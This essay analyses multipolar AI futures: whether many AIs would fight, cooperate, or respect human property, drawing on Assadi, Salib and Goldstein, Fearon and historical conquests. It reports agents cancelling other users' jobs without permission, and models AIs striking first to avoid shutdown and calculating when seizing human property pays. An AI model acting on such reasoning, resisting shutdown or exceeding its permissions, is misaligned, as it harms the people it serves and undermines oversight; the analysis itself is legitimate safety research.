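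*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) compared one agent acting for everybody with a team in which each user had an agent, over 77 scenarios with a shared resource. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while a team of agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent. Larger teams often stalled. When the team grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

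More communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic where urgent patients competed for appointments, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 percent of the time without direct messages and 70 percent with them. But adding a few instructions, such as to book the patient before ending the call, raised the success rate of teams with messages to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for a single agent. In the computing task, having a team leader who ranked the jobs by value made a large difference.

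These failures offer little reassurance. If a few sentences of instruction can turn a poor team into an excellent one, the agents already had the necessary ability, and superhuman AIs could presumably write such instructions for themselves. The results show how models from 2026 behave by default on office tasks when none of them is trying to gain power. They are much better evidence about accidents in the early months of a takeoff than about how well superintelligences could conspire.

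### War between the AIs

If the AIs can't agree, they may fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that people could then become civilian casualties even if many of the AIs are aligned. They add that if such conflicts never ended, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI.

With more AIs, there are more pairs that could go to war. Twenty AIs form 190 pairs, and four form six. If each pair had a 0.1 percent chance per year of going to war, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one war would be 17 percent with 20 AIs and 0.6 percent with four. This calculation probably overstates the difference, because an AI surrounded by 19 others has to consider how the rest will react if it attacks one. But alliances can draw all the AIs into a war that began between two.

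A war between AIs could kill people even if neither side was targeting them. AIs need electricity and chips, but not the food, clean water and breathable air that people need. Two AIs might fight with poisons or engineered diseases and regard the damage as limited because their data centres survived. A fast takeoff makes such wars more likely, since an AI that expects a rival to outgrow it within weeks has a reason to strike first. AIs also wouldn't be the only ones with weapons. The Foresight Institute points out that any plan for the future has to work in a world with several militaries, each able to start a very destructive war.

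Assadi questions whether the sides would be AIs and humans. Most ways of dividing the world never lead to war, and he thinks mixed coalitions of people and AIs are at least as natural. People would then have powerful allies, but the other side would count them among its enemies. Such coalitions might fight as states have, though with much greater speed and force, and leave many survivors. Extinction is therefore probably less likely than when all the AIs unite against people, although a terrible war is more likely.

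### Competition without an attack

People could also lose everything without any AI attacking them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person or machine is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process continues in the same direction whoever carries it out. The competitive pressure to automate that Kulveit and colleagues describe is an example. In the best-known story, automated companies increasingly trade with each other and need nothing from anybody else. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

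One objection is that aligned AIs would compete too. A company run by an aligned AI could automate just as fully, earn just as much, and use its profits for its shareholders, who would not want it to poison them. This is a good reply about each company's own profits, but it is less convincing about pollution, because each company gains from its own output while everyone shares the damage. An aligned company that polluted less would have higher costs, and only a rule that applied to all companies would protect it from being undercut.

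Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a related argument from natural selection. If AIs vary and compete, those that put the most into their own growth and influence will become more common, whatever their developers intended. Suppose half of all wealth belongs to AIs that reinvest everything, and half to AIs that give 10 percent of their growth to people. After the selfish AIs double their wealth ten times, the generous ones own a third of the total. After 30 doublings, they own a ninth. Those 30 doublings take 30 years if the selfish AIs' wealth doubles every year, or two and a half years if it doubles every month.

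But after ten doublings the generous AIs are 512 times as rich as they were, so the people they support could live very well. A shrinking share of wealth becomes dangerous if others can outbid people for land and energy, or if power over the law goes to whoever owns the most. Kulveit and colleagues expect the second.

A fast scenario, sometimes called the flash economy, takes only a few months. A breakthrough leaks or its inventors publish it, and organisations run entirely by AI spread before anyone can regulate them. Governments are reluctant to interfere because the organisations are very useful at first, and there is no single company behind them that a government could shut down. By the time they do obvious harm, they have their own infrastructure. Factories probably can't multiply that quickly, so most of the displacement would come in the years after the takeoff. But the takeoff may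 determine whether people still have enough power in those years to tax or restrain the AIs.

### The case for many AIs

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026) that many competing AIs are the safer choice despite all this. He compares a world of widely available AI to democracy, which is messy but has checks and balances. He expects accidents and crimes, as with earlier technologies, but argues that most of those technologies made life better overall. He considers the fear of runaway AI largely hypothetical, but thinks a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. He therefore puts the burden of proof on people who want a single AI. One reader replied that variety isn't good in itself, giving the example of a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

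Naam is right that having many AIs makes tyranny harder. If 20 developers control 20 obedient AIs, a would-be dictator who controls one of them has to defeat or buy off the other 19. His historical argument is weaker when applied to AI takeover, because the printing press didn't have goals and societies had generations to get used to it. The reader's comparison is fair if one misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe, but much less so if the other AIs can stop it.

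Having many AIs also gives people more attempts at alignment. If the first AI turns out badly but can't take over, developers can study what went wrong and do better with the next. Almost every difficult technology has improved this way, and the methods developers use on today's models came largely from trial and error with earlier ones. Developers also have less reason to cut corners to be first if the winner can't dominate everyone.

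A fast takeoff weakens both of these advantages. Developers can learn from earlier attempts if 20 AIs mature over ten years, but they have little time to do so if all 20 mature within the same few months. If a training run takes three months, the last developer may have started before the first discovered a problem. A lead of a few months can also become a large gap in ability, so coming second again looks dangerous and the pressure to hurry returns.

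Variety is the advantage most likely to survive a fast takeoff, because it doesn't need time once the takeoff has begun. Different training data, different methods, and monitors from rival companies would all make shared failures less likely. But developers would have to introduce these differences before the takeoff, while each still has good reasons to copy whatever works best for the others.

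## Why many AIs might respect human property

Once AIs do all the work, people would have to live on what they own, such as land, buildings and shares, because they would have little else to offer. The AIs could easily take this property. Assadi nevertheless expects many AIs to leave it alone, as long as the AIs own property themselves. If he is right, people could be fairly safe among much stronger AIs that don't care about them at all.

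### An owner's reason not to steal

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AIs earn money and own property. He told Filan on AXRP that this doesn't make sense yet for a model like Claude Opus 4.5, and would only make sense for AIs whose goals stay much the same across situations. Such an AI could refuse work, demand wages, sign contracts and hold land or shares as a person can. People could own anything, including the companies that make the AIs, except the AIs themselves.

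An AI with savings has a reason to oppose other AIs seizing human property, because the seizure would set a precedent for the strong to take from the weak, and that AI may be one of the weak later. Even an AI that wants only paperclips could follow this reasoning. It could work, invest and spend the proceeds on paperclips, and joining a revolt would put all of that at risk.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could seize it by amending the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Divided equally, the property would come to about $3,000 for every other American. Assadi thinks other Americans hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards. People who expect to lose what they build stop building,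 so even those who lost nothing would find less to buy.

His example of this is War Communism, the policy of Russia's Bolshevik government from 1918 to 1921. The government took over industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and Moscow and what is now St. Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so the policy can't account for all of this. And the Bolsheviks robbed the people who ran the factories and grew the food. Humans would be owners who produce nothing, so the example is weaker evidence that AIs would lose by robbing them.

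A simple calculation shows how much fear it would take to deter the AIs. Suppose people own a share s of everything, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Let p be the added chance that the AI later loses everything because of the precedent. On average, the seizure pays only if

(1 − p) / (1 − s) > 1,

which simplifies to p < s. If people own 30 percent of everything, an added risk of 20 percent won't stop the AIs. If people own 2 percent, an added risk of 3 percent will. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, because they will earn more and invest it, so the temptation should shrink over time. Economic damage reduces it further. If the seizure shrinks the economy by a tenth, taking 10 percent from people gains the AIs nothing even if they have no fear at all. But p could also be close to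 zero, if the AIs are sure that nobody will ever treat them as they treated people.

AIs could respect human property without liking people or sharing their instincts. Assadi points out that for most of history humans were hunter-gatherers, with very weak property rights. A good hunter who kept his kill to himself faced ridicule, then ostracism, and sometimes murder. Large societies respect property because it is a useful rule that everyone expects everyone else to follow, and AIs could follow it for the same reason. The idea goes back at least to "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 piece by the economist Robin Hanson.

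AIs would abandon the rule if a different one suited them better. Assadi considers three alternatives, in which all property belongs to one superintelligence, to AIs that are superhumanly good at coordinating, or to AIs in general. His argument does not rule out the first. If a single AI can do everything by itself, there are no other owners who might be alarmed by a robbery or stop trading with the thief, and there is no stronger AI to fear. Many AIs that always acted together would be in the same position. Even among 20 competing AIs, one that was certain to remain the strongest would have little reason to worry about setting a precedent. So people's safety depends more on how many AIs expect to be overtaken than on how many AIs there are.

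### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a *Virginia Law Review* article, also want AIs to own property, but mainly so that AIs and people can trade. They model people and AIs as two players. Under current law, a company owns its AI and will usually shut down or retrain one that has unwanted goals. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to strike first. "Attack" in their game means any attempt to disempower the other side for good, so shutting an AI down counts as an attack too. The numbers are illustrative:

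| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking an aggressive one yields 1,000 instead of 0. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish AIs for attacking doesn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down.

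Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help, but the result is fragile. Suppose such a right makes people treat AIs a little better while still exploiting them, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting. But if the two payoffs from a one-sided attack total only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone.

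Trade increases the total that people and AIs can share. Salib and Goldstein suppose that courts enforce contracts between them, and that each deal is worth 3 to each side. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. One deal is worth far less than the 5,000 that a side could gain by attacking, but an attack ends all future deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001.

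This makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack as well, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Let V be the total value of peaceful trade to each side, and c the chance that the other side is peaceful. Peace is the better choice if

c > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

The more people and AIs gain from trade, the less they need to trust each other. If V is just above 5,000, each side has to be almost certain that the other will cooperate. If V is 6,000, a 50 percent chance is enough, and if it is 14,000, a 10 percent chance is enough.

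The count of 1,667 also depends on valuing distant gains as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more deals, but it can also limit the total value of trade, however long it lasts. If gains lose 5 percent of their value for each year of delay, a permanent income is worth only 20 times its yearly amount. Trade would have to bring an AI 250 a year to match an attack worth 5,000. An AI that is more impatient, or that expects people to have little to sell soon, would need more.

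People therefore have to go on producing something that AIs want. They could sell their land and other resources, but only once. Their labour could stay valuable for longer, even if AIs do every job better. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that only wants to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to look after its servers, because people don't run on chips and hiring them leaves all of the AI's chips free to search for primes. If it is short of electricity, it has a reason to cut off people's supply, because they use electricity too. MIRI's comparison with horses, which people replaced with cars, suggests that the second outcome is a serious possibility.

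Assadi's argument doesn't depend on AIs wanting human labour. In the future he describes, people can live entirely off their property. But his argument requires many AIs. Salib and Goldstein think the AI side may well be a single actor, and their argument still works if it is, provided the AI isn't strong enough to defeat humanity without much risk. Trade might therefore protect people in the early years of a slow takeoff with one AI. After human work has lost its value, AIs' fear that their own property would be taken next might protect people, but only if there are many AIs. In a fast takeoff with one AI, the AI has no reason for this fear and may soon stop needing trade.

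### Whether idle owners are safe

Filan said on the AXRP podcast that he doubted robbing people would frighten the AIs. An attack on Alaska would alarm other Americans, he argued, because Alaskans are so much like them and also work and own property. But if people no longer did anything useful, AIs could take property only from those who didn't work, and no productive AI would have to worry about losing its own.

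Assadi replied by describing three kinds of AI, all more capable than people: A is the weakest, B is better, and C is very good. The A AIs do useful work now, but one day nobody will need them, although they will still have their savings. They will then be in the same position as people today. A rule that takes property from the idle would hurt anyone who plans to retire. If AI keeps improving, the B and C AIs can expect to become obsolete too. An AI that is useful for five years and then hopes to live on its savings for fifty will be an idle owner for most of its existence.

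Developers might upgrade old AIs instead of leaving them behind. Assadi answered that people might get upgrades too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan thought people would be harder to upgrade, because engineers can design AIs for easy upgrades and nobody designed the human brain that way. Filan seems right, and an AI that expects upgrades for as long as it exists has much less reason to protect the idle. Progress might also stop one day, though Assadi suggested that changing fashions could still put AIs out of work, much as one craze for children's bracelets replaces another. This reply is weak because a new fashion rarely makes anyone's skills worthless.

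Even AIs that will never become obsolete may depend on others that will. Suppose the best AIs do 60 percent of all work and weaker ones do 40 percent. If the best AIs rob people, the weaker ones may go on strike or demand higher wages. A strike that halved their output would cut total output by 20 percent, a loss that could easily exceed the value of people's property. Filan objected that the best AIs could also destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, so they would gain more from conquest than people do. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own first. Small, cheap models may also always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, so the best AIs would have to replace any they destroyed.

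*The Market and the Jungle* (Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli, 2026) studies a similar choice among people. It compares a market, in which public authorities enforce property rights, with a "jungle", in which the strong decide what the weak produce and consume. People in the jungle have to choose an occupation before they know their place in the order of power, which the model draws at random. If everyone is identical and behaves alike in the jungle, each person does at least as well in the market.

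This supports Assadi's argument when applied to AIs that can't predict their future rank. But everyone would know people's rank, so AIs could want secure property among themselves and see no need to include people. The model better supports letting AIs own property in the first place. A group may prefer the jungle if the market bars it from occupations open to it there, and current law bars AIs from earning or owning anything.

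### A test with coalitions

In "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies" (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model the fear of being next. Any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else, who then lose everything. Nobody can make binding promises, so the winners may turn on each other afterwards. A group therefore forms only if it would not then split. If several groups meet this condition, the one with the least total power forms, because members divide the gains in proportion to their power and each gets a larger share in a less powerful group.

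The model is about politics under weak institutions. Applying it to AIs is an added illustration, and the power levels are invented:

| Power of the three AIs | Power of people | Who stays | Who is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.5 | The three AIs | People |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1.5 | People and the AIs with 3 and 4 | The AI with 5 |
| 1, 3 and 4.2 | 0.5 | Everyone | Nobody |

In the first row, the AIs with strengths 3 and 4 could expel the strongest AI, but the stronger of the two would then turn on the weaker one. The weaker one can foresee this, so it refuses to join. The fear of being next protects the AIs from each other, but it doesn't protect people, because the three AIs would stay together without them.

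In the second row, the weaker AIs can form a stable group with people. The AI with a power of 4 can't expel its two partners, because they have 4.5 between them. The group has 8.5 of the total power of 13.5, so it expels the strongest AI and takes what it owns. People need a power of at least 1 for this to work. With less, the AI with a power of 4 would outweigh its partners and the group would split.

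People can matter even if they are very weak, as the third row shows. Without people, the strongest AI has power 4.2 against a combined 4 for the other two, and could expel both. With people, the others have a combined 4.5, so it cannot. The two weaker AIs therefore need people's support to avoid being expelled, although people have less than 6 percent of the total power. The weaker AIs and people also cannot safely join to expel the strongest AI, because the AI with power 3 would then dominate the remaining group.

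So the fear of being next protects people only if their removal would upset the balance among the AIs. The model leaves out the economic damage from expelling people and changes in power over time, both of which Assadi relies on. An AI with a power of 5 today that expects to have 1 in ten years has more reason to be careful than these examples suggest. But people should probably still try to keep some real power, such as control over chip factories or weapons, and not rely on property alone.

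### Dodos, hens and ice cream

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same idea in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that there will be many AIs of similar strength. Even if there are, they don't expect people to benefit from the AIs' laws, just as dodos didn't benefit from human property law. Other AIs might not see an AI that robs people as a thief, much as a farmer's neighbours don't see him as a thief for taking his hens' eggs. If AIs can inspect each other's minds, they won't need to judge another AI's honesty by how it treats people.

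Assadi responded to the comparison with animals by arguing that people don't trade with them mainly because animals can't understand an offer. He borrowed an example from Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI: if ants could understand instructions and wages, people could hire them to clean the insides of pipes. People do understand trade, and they would not need to understand everything AIs do with each other. A man selling ice cream on a beach may have no idea how Amazon organises its business, but Amazon doesn't take his property. This example is a little too reassuring, because the seller is protected by police and courts that Amazon doesn't run. In a world where AIs do all the work, they would probably run the police and the courts too.

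Filan objected that people kill pigs, even though pigs seem to understand in some sense that they don't want to die. By Assadi's reasoning, people should hesitate to do this, because they are setting an example for AIs that may one day be stronger than they are. Assadi replied that animals don't themselves follow a rule against killing. He added that most people have never imagined a stronger being judging them, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He also wondered whether he should go back to being a vegetarian.

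But some people have imagined it. Filan's impression is that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. People who work on AI risk are the most familiar with the idea of a stronger successor, and most of them haven't changed what they eat because of it, though many may not believe that AIs would copy their example.

### A line around AI

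AIs might agree to respect each other's property but not human property. This is a more serious problem for Assadi than the objection about idle owners, because the A AIs would be safe under such an agreement even after they retired. No AI would have to fear being next, so p in the earlier calculation would be close to zero.

Assadi replies that the line might later move. He cites the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who wrote the lines about failing to speak out when the Nazis came for others. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. AIs might similarly worry that a rule against human owners would later be extended to old AIs. But the history also supports the other side, because the Nazis took the property of Germany's Jews while most other German owners went on working and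 investing. When it is clear whose property is being taken, other owners can feel quite safe, at least for a while.

How natural the boundary between AIs and people looks may depend on how people treat AIs. If every AI is someone's property, all AIs have the same grievance against the same owners. Assadi points to slave revolts, which often ended in indiscriminate killing. In 1804, Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of the French who remained there. If AIs could own property, some of them would be partners, creditors or tenants of people, and a revolt of all AIs against all people would make less sense to them. Mixed ownership would also make it harder to seize human property without affecting AIs. If people hold half the deposits in a bank, cancelling those deposits enriches whoever owns the bank and may scare away the AIs that hold the other half. But a law could instead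 transfer every human account to a common fund, and computers would carry it out in seconds.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the arrangement to a city where mice own most of the property and human residents have to obey them. They can't say when or how this would change, but they expect the humans to end up with nearly all the power. The comparison is convincing if people try to keep most of the world's wealth and give all the orders. It is less convincing for the future Assadi expects, in which AIs own nearly everything and people keep a small share, because the AIs would then gain much less by changing the rules.

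The first theft might also set off others. Filan asked what would happen if each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property, and one seizure made the next more likely. The chance of at least one seizure would be about 10 percent with 20 AIs and about 63 percent with 200. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, though he thought other AIs might stop the thief. People would then depend on those AIs to act while the thefts were still small.

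### Why anyone would build such AIs

Companies may not want to build AIs that can keep their wages. Filan has suggested that giving AIs property rights is secretly a proposal to pause AI development, since few companies would pay for expensive training if the AI kept what it earned. One compromise is to give the company a share of the AI's earnings. If training costs $1 billion and the company keeps 10 percent, the AI has to earn $10 billion before the company recovers the cost.

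Assadi's preferred answer is that companies would train AIs that want to hand over most of their wages. A company that was bad at alignment would then lose money. The danger of a revolt, by contrast, gives each company too little reason to be careful, because it falls on everybody. But as Filan pointed out, a company that can make an AI give up its wages willingly can probably make it behave well in other ways too, and then people hardly need property rights to protect them. Assadi agreed that property rights would be much less useful if alignment were certain to last. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align but thinks later generations may gradually drift from the goals of the first.

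Property rights are therefore mainly a backup for when alignment has begun to fail. Assadi guesses that the risk of extinction or human slavery might be twice as high without them. They can help only if AIs already have savings to lose when their goals start to drift, and the first AIs to get these rights will be the ones for which the backup is least needed.

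## Whether property rights survive a fast takeoff

AIs need time to build up savings. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi writes that his proposal works better the slower the takeoff, because a slow takeoff makes it easier to bring AIs into the existing property system until they depend on it. A fast takeoff with 20 AIs has the many owners his argument needs, but doesn't give them enough time to become dependent on the system.

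### Power before wealth

Assadi expects AIs to take part in the human economy for a long time because their abilities are so uneven. When he wrote the essay, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight, and they could not do physical work. If AIs stay this uneven as they improve, they will not suddenly go from being too primitive for the economy to being too advanced to need it. They will work alongside people for years, and by the time human labour is worthless, they will hold their wealth under laws that people made.

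A fast takeoff leaves only a few months to establish property rights for AIs. Lawmakers might wait for AIs with stable goals, as Assadi suggests. If those AIs then surpass people within six months, about the time a parliament needs to pass one difficult bill, then in that period governments have to recognise them as owners, courts have to settle the first disputes, and the AIs have to earn property worth protecting.

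Even if the law were ready, the AIs would become powerful before they became rich. Suppose that AIs own 1 percent of all wealth at the start, and that their wealth grows by 50 percent a year while everyone else's stays the same. As before, a seizure pays unless the added risk of later losing everything is larger than people's share of wealth. That share depends on when the AIs become strong enough to try:

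| AIs are strong enough after | AIs' share of wealth | People's share, and the added risk needed to deter a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 5 years | 7% | 93% |
| 10 years | 37% | 63% |
| 15 years | 82% | 18% |
| 20 years | 97% | 3% |

After one year, only near-certain ruin would deter the AIs from a seizure. Faster earnings don't change this much, since people would still own 91 percent of all wealth if the AIs' wealth grew tenfold in the first year. The calculation leaves out the damage that a seizure would do to the economy, which could be severe while people still run the mines and power stations. In the first months, the prospect of this damage probably protects people's property better than any fear of setting a precedent, but only until robots can do the work.

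Twenty newly superhuman AIs might adopt the existing property rules among themselves, but they could exclude people. They would lose a lot by doing so if they had spent years building up shared debts, contracts and investments with people, but hardly any of these ties would have time to form in a fast takeoff.

The protection that Salib and Goldstein expect from trade has a similar weakness. In their example, peace is worth more than an attack only if people and AIs still have at least 1,667 deals ahead of them. They could make that many in six months, at about nine a day. But an AI that expects people's work to be worthless by a certain date can count the deals that remain, and once there are fewer than 1,667, attacking is worth more than trading. People can make the same calculation, so each side has a reason to attack first.

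### Promises that will be easy to break

AIs could promise while they are still weak to leave human property alone when they are strong. Political scientists have studied why promises like this fail. War destroys things, so two sides would nearly always prefer some division of what they are disputing to fighting over it. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), describes several reasons why they may fight anyway. One is the commitment problem, in which nobody can enforce the division once one side would gain by breaking it.

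Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and one side is in decline. If the declining side fights now, it has a 70 percent chance of winning both prizes and loses 0.1 by fighting, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it. If it keeps the peace, the rising side can give it at most the whole first prize now. In the second period, the rising side will give it only what it could get by fighting then, which is its new chance of winning minus 0.1.

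| Declining side's later chance of winning | Most it can get in the first period | What it gets in the second | Peace is worth at most | Fighting now is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 60 percent, the two sides can find a peaceful division. If it falls to 20 percent, the declining side fights. The rising side could prevent this with a firm promise of slightly more than 0.3 in the second period, and if fighting costs the rising side 0.1 too, both would be better off. But when the second period comes, the rising side will have no reason to hand over more than 0.1. Fearon points out that the declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

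Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the size of the shift between one round of bargaining and the next is what matters. Suppose that war destroys a fraction d of everything, and that both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. Bargaining then breaks down if the declining side's chance of winning falls in a single round by more than

d / (1 − d).

If war destroys a tenth of everything, the limit on how far power can shift between negotiations without causing war is about 11 percentage points. Suppose people's chance of winning a conflict with AIs falls from 70 to 20 percent, and governments need a year to renegotiate. If the fall takes ten years, the chance drops by 5 points a round, so peace can hold. If it takes one year, the chance drops by 50 points at once, and people do better to fight. People lose the same amount of power in both cases. The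 slow takeoff is peaceful because they give way a little each year, so they may still end up with very little. Peace could also hold in the fast takeoff if war were destructive enough. If war would destroy half of everything, the limit would be 100 points, which no shift could exceed.

People could fight by shutting AIs down or taking their savings while this is still possible. A reader of *Beyond control*, an essay in favour of AI rights, asked why people wouldn't pass a law to confiscate the wealth of AIs that had become very rich. The AIs might also foresee this, and if they expect confiscation before they are strong enough to resist it, their property gives them little reason to wait.

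Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies this literature to AI and expects sudden shifts in power to be common, because AI abilities sometimes jump suddenly and AIs may improve themselves. He notes that gradual shifts may still leave room for a bargain, but that some bargains themselves shift power. Agreeing to let AIs improve themselves makes them stronger, and agreeing to let people switch them off makes them weaker, so neither side can easily concede. Property rights are probably a bargain of this kind, since an AI with savings can buy chips. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI ability, which would slow the takeoff.

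His analysis covers only AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity. People would have nothing to bargain with against vastly stronger AIs, which could defeat them with almost no loss to themselves. In a fast takeoff, the period in which bargaining makes sense could last only a few months.

Rivalry among the AIs creates the same problem, and it weakens Assadi's argument that AIs will respect property because newer ones will one day overtake them. In a slow takeoff, an AI that expects to be overtaken in ten years has time to help build courts and alliances that will protect it and can protect people too. In a fast takeoff, an AI that expects to be overtaken in two months has to trust that the next leader will respect untested rules. If it doubts this, it does better to use its strength now, and seizing human-owned power stations and chip factories may be the quickest way to keep up.

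An advantage to striking first makes peace harder to keep. If whichever of two AIs attacks first wins 80 percent of the time, then by Fearon's formula no peace between them can hold unless fighting would destroy or use up resources of theirs worth at least 60 percent of what is at stake.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro, who argue that the commitment problem causes wars only when combined with uncertainty. Without uncertainty, a rising side would know that its rise will provoke an attack, and could decide not to rise. Their main example is the Iraq War of 2003, which the United States began partly over a nuclear programme that did not exist. Their argument is fairly good news for a slow takeoff, because inspectors could watch it and reduce the uncertainty. In a fast takeoff, most of the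 change happens inside a few laboratories, so governments would have to guess which AIs were dangerous. They might shut down harmless ones or leave dangerous ones running.

AIs may eventually be able to make promises that they can't break. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects developers to have good reasons to build such AIs, because others could then trust them, for example to erase private information. But these AIs could also make threats that they can't back out of, which makes extortion easier. People would also need to check that an AI's promise was unbreakable, and in a fast takeoff they would have to repeat the check for every new version.

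In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a similar problem between states. They suggest that the United States could reduce the risk of a preventive attack by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten its rivals. An AI could show restraint most convincingly by giving up some of the means to break its word, such as control over its own power supply. It would have to give them up early, and it would fall behind any rival that kept them.

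### When one AI breaks the rule

Suppose most of the 20 AIs respect human property. In Filan's example from AXRP, each has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some of it, so there is about a 10 percent chance of at least one seizure. How much people then lose depends mainly on how the other 19 AIs react. If the thief gets away with it and each of the others has a 10 percent chance of doing the same, about two will on average, and their success will encourage the rest. If the others punish the thief and the chance of copying is only 2 percent, the first seizure leads to 0.4 more on average, and the spread will usually stop there.

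These figures are for AIs that make their choices independently. If all 20 were so alike that they always made the same choice, the chance of any seizure would be only 0.5 percent, but all 20 would take part, leaving none to oppose it.

A slow takeoff gives AIs more opportunities to steal. If each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing property per year, 20 AIs over ten years have the same 63 percent chance of at least one seizure as 200 AIs in one year. But a slow takeoff also gives courts and other AIs time to trace the property and return it. In a fast takeoff where ability doubles every month, an AI that spends what it stole on chips could become too powerful for them to make it return the property before anybody agrees on what it took.

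Assadi suggests that AIs might police each other. He thinks the United States should have policed the white settlers who were moving onto Cherokee land in the early nineteenth century. Filan answered that the United States could hardly have policed Andrew Jackson, who was its president. Other AIs could probably stop a weak AI from stealing, but they might have no way to stop the strongest one.

The AIs would also have to agree on who does the policing. Suppose stopping a thief uses resources worth 5, and the restored confidence is worth 1 to each of the other 19 AIs. Together they gain 19 and spend 5, but no AI gains by acting alone, so they have to organise. AIs that can organise a police force within weeks can probably also agree within weeks that human property doesn't count. If they had years, they might build the force around human courts and include people in it, which would make it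 harder to turn against humans.

### What earlier conquerors took

People who worry about AI often point to conquests by societies with better technology. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that, until relatively recently, people didn't even respect the property of humans from other cultures. Assadi thinks this history is exaggerated, and that conquerors seldom took everything. He discusses four main cases:

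| | Gap in power | Shared legal order | What the weaker side lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmania, from 1803 | Enormous | None | All its land |
| The Cherokee, 1830s | Large, though they had adopted modern farming | Treaties with the United States | Nearly all its homeland, in return for land further west |
| British India | Smaller | Treaties with many princes, and later British courts | Political control and tax revenue, while many owners kept their land |
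| Mexico, from 1519 | Large in weapons | None at first | Political control, gold and tribute, while some nobles and cities kept land |

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which colonizers clearly gained by taking everything. By his account, rising seas had isolated the Tasmanians for about 12,000 years, they had lost most of their technology, and they had no government that the British could negotiate with. Settlers killed many of them in a brief war, and the authorities moved the survivors to a small island, where they gradually died out.

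Parts of this are disputed. Many people in Tasmania today have Aboriginal ancestors and reject the claim that their people are extinct. There also seem to have been negotiations. In 1846, Aboriginal people whom the authorities had sent to Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it. If they were right, Tasmania illustrates the commitment problem as well as a huge gap in power.

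Assadi expects people to do better than the Tasmanians did because the gap between people and AIs will start small, and because both will already belong to the same property system when the gap becomes large. Both reasons depend on a takeoff slow enough for the shared system to be in place before then.

The Cherokee did have legal ties to the stronger side. President Jefferson wanted Native American nations to take up modern farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could be pressed to sell the rest. The Cherokee took up modern farming and adopted a government modelled on the American one. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory. Jackson's government pressed ahead with removal anyway. In 1838 soldiers began forcing the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

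Assadi argues that this was a mistake even in selfish terms, because nations further west learned not to trust American promises and fought harder. He may be right about the later wars, but settlers got the land at once, and the distrust harmed other people years later. Landowners in New York had little reason to fear they would be next. The Cherokee were still a separate nation with its own territory, whereas Assadi hopes that people and AIs will own shares in the same companies. Shared ownership might protect people better, but it takes longer to set up than a treaty.

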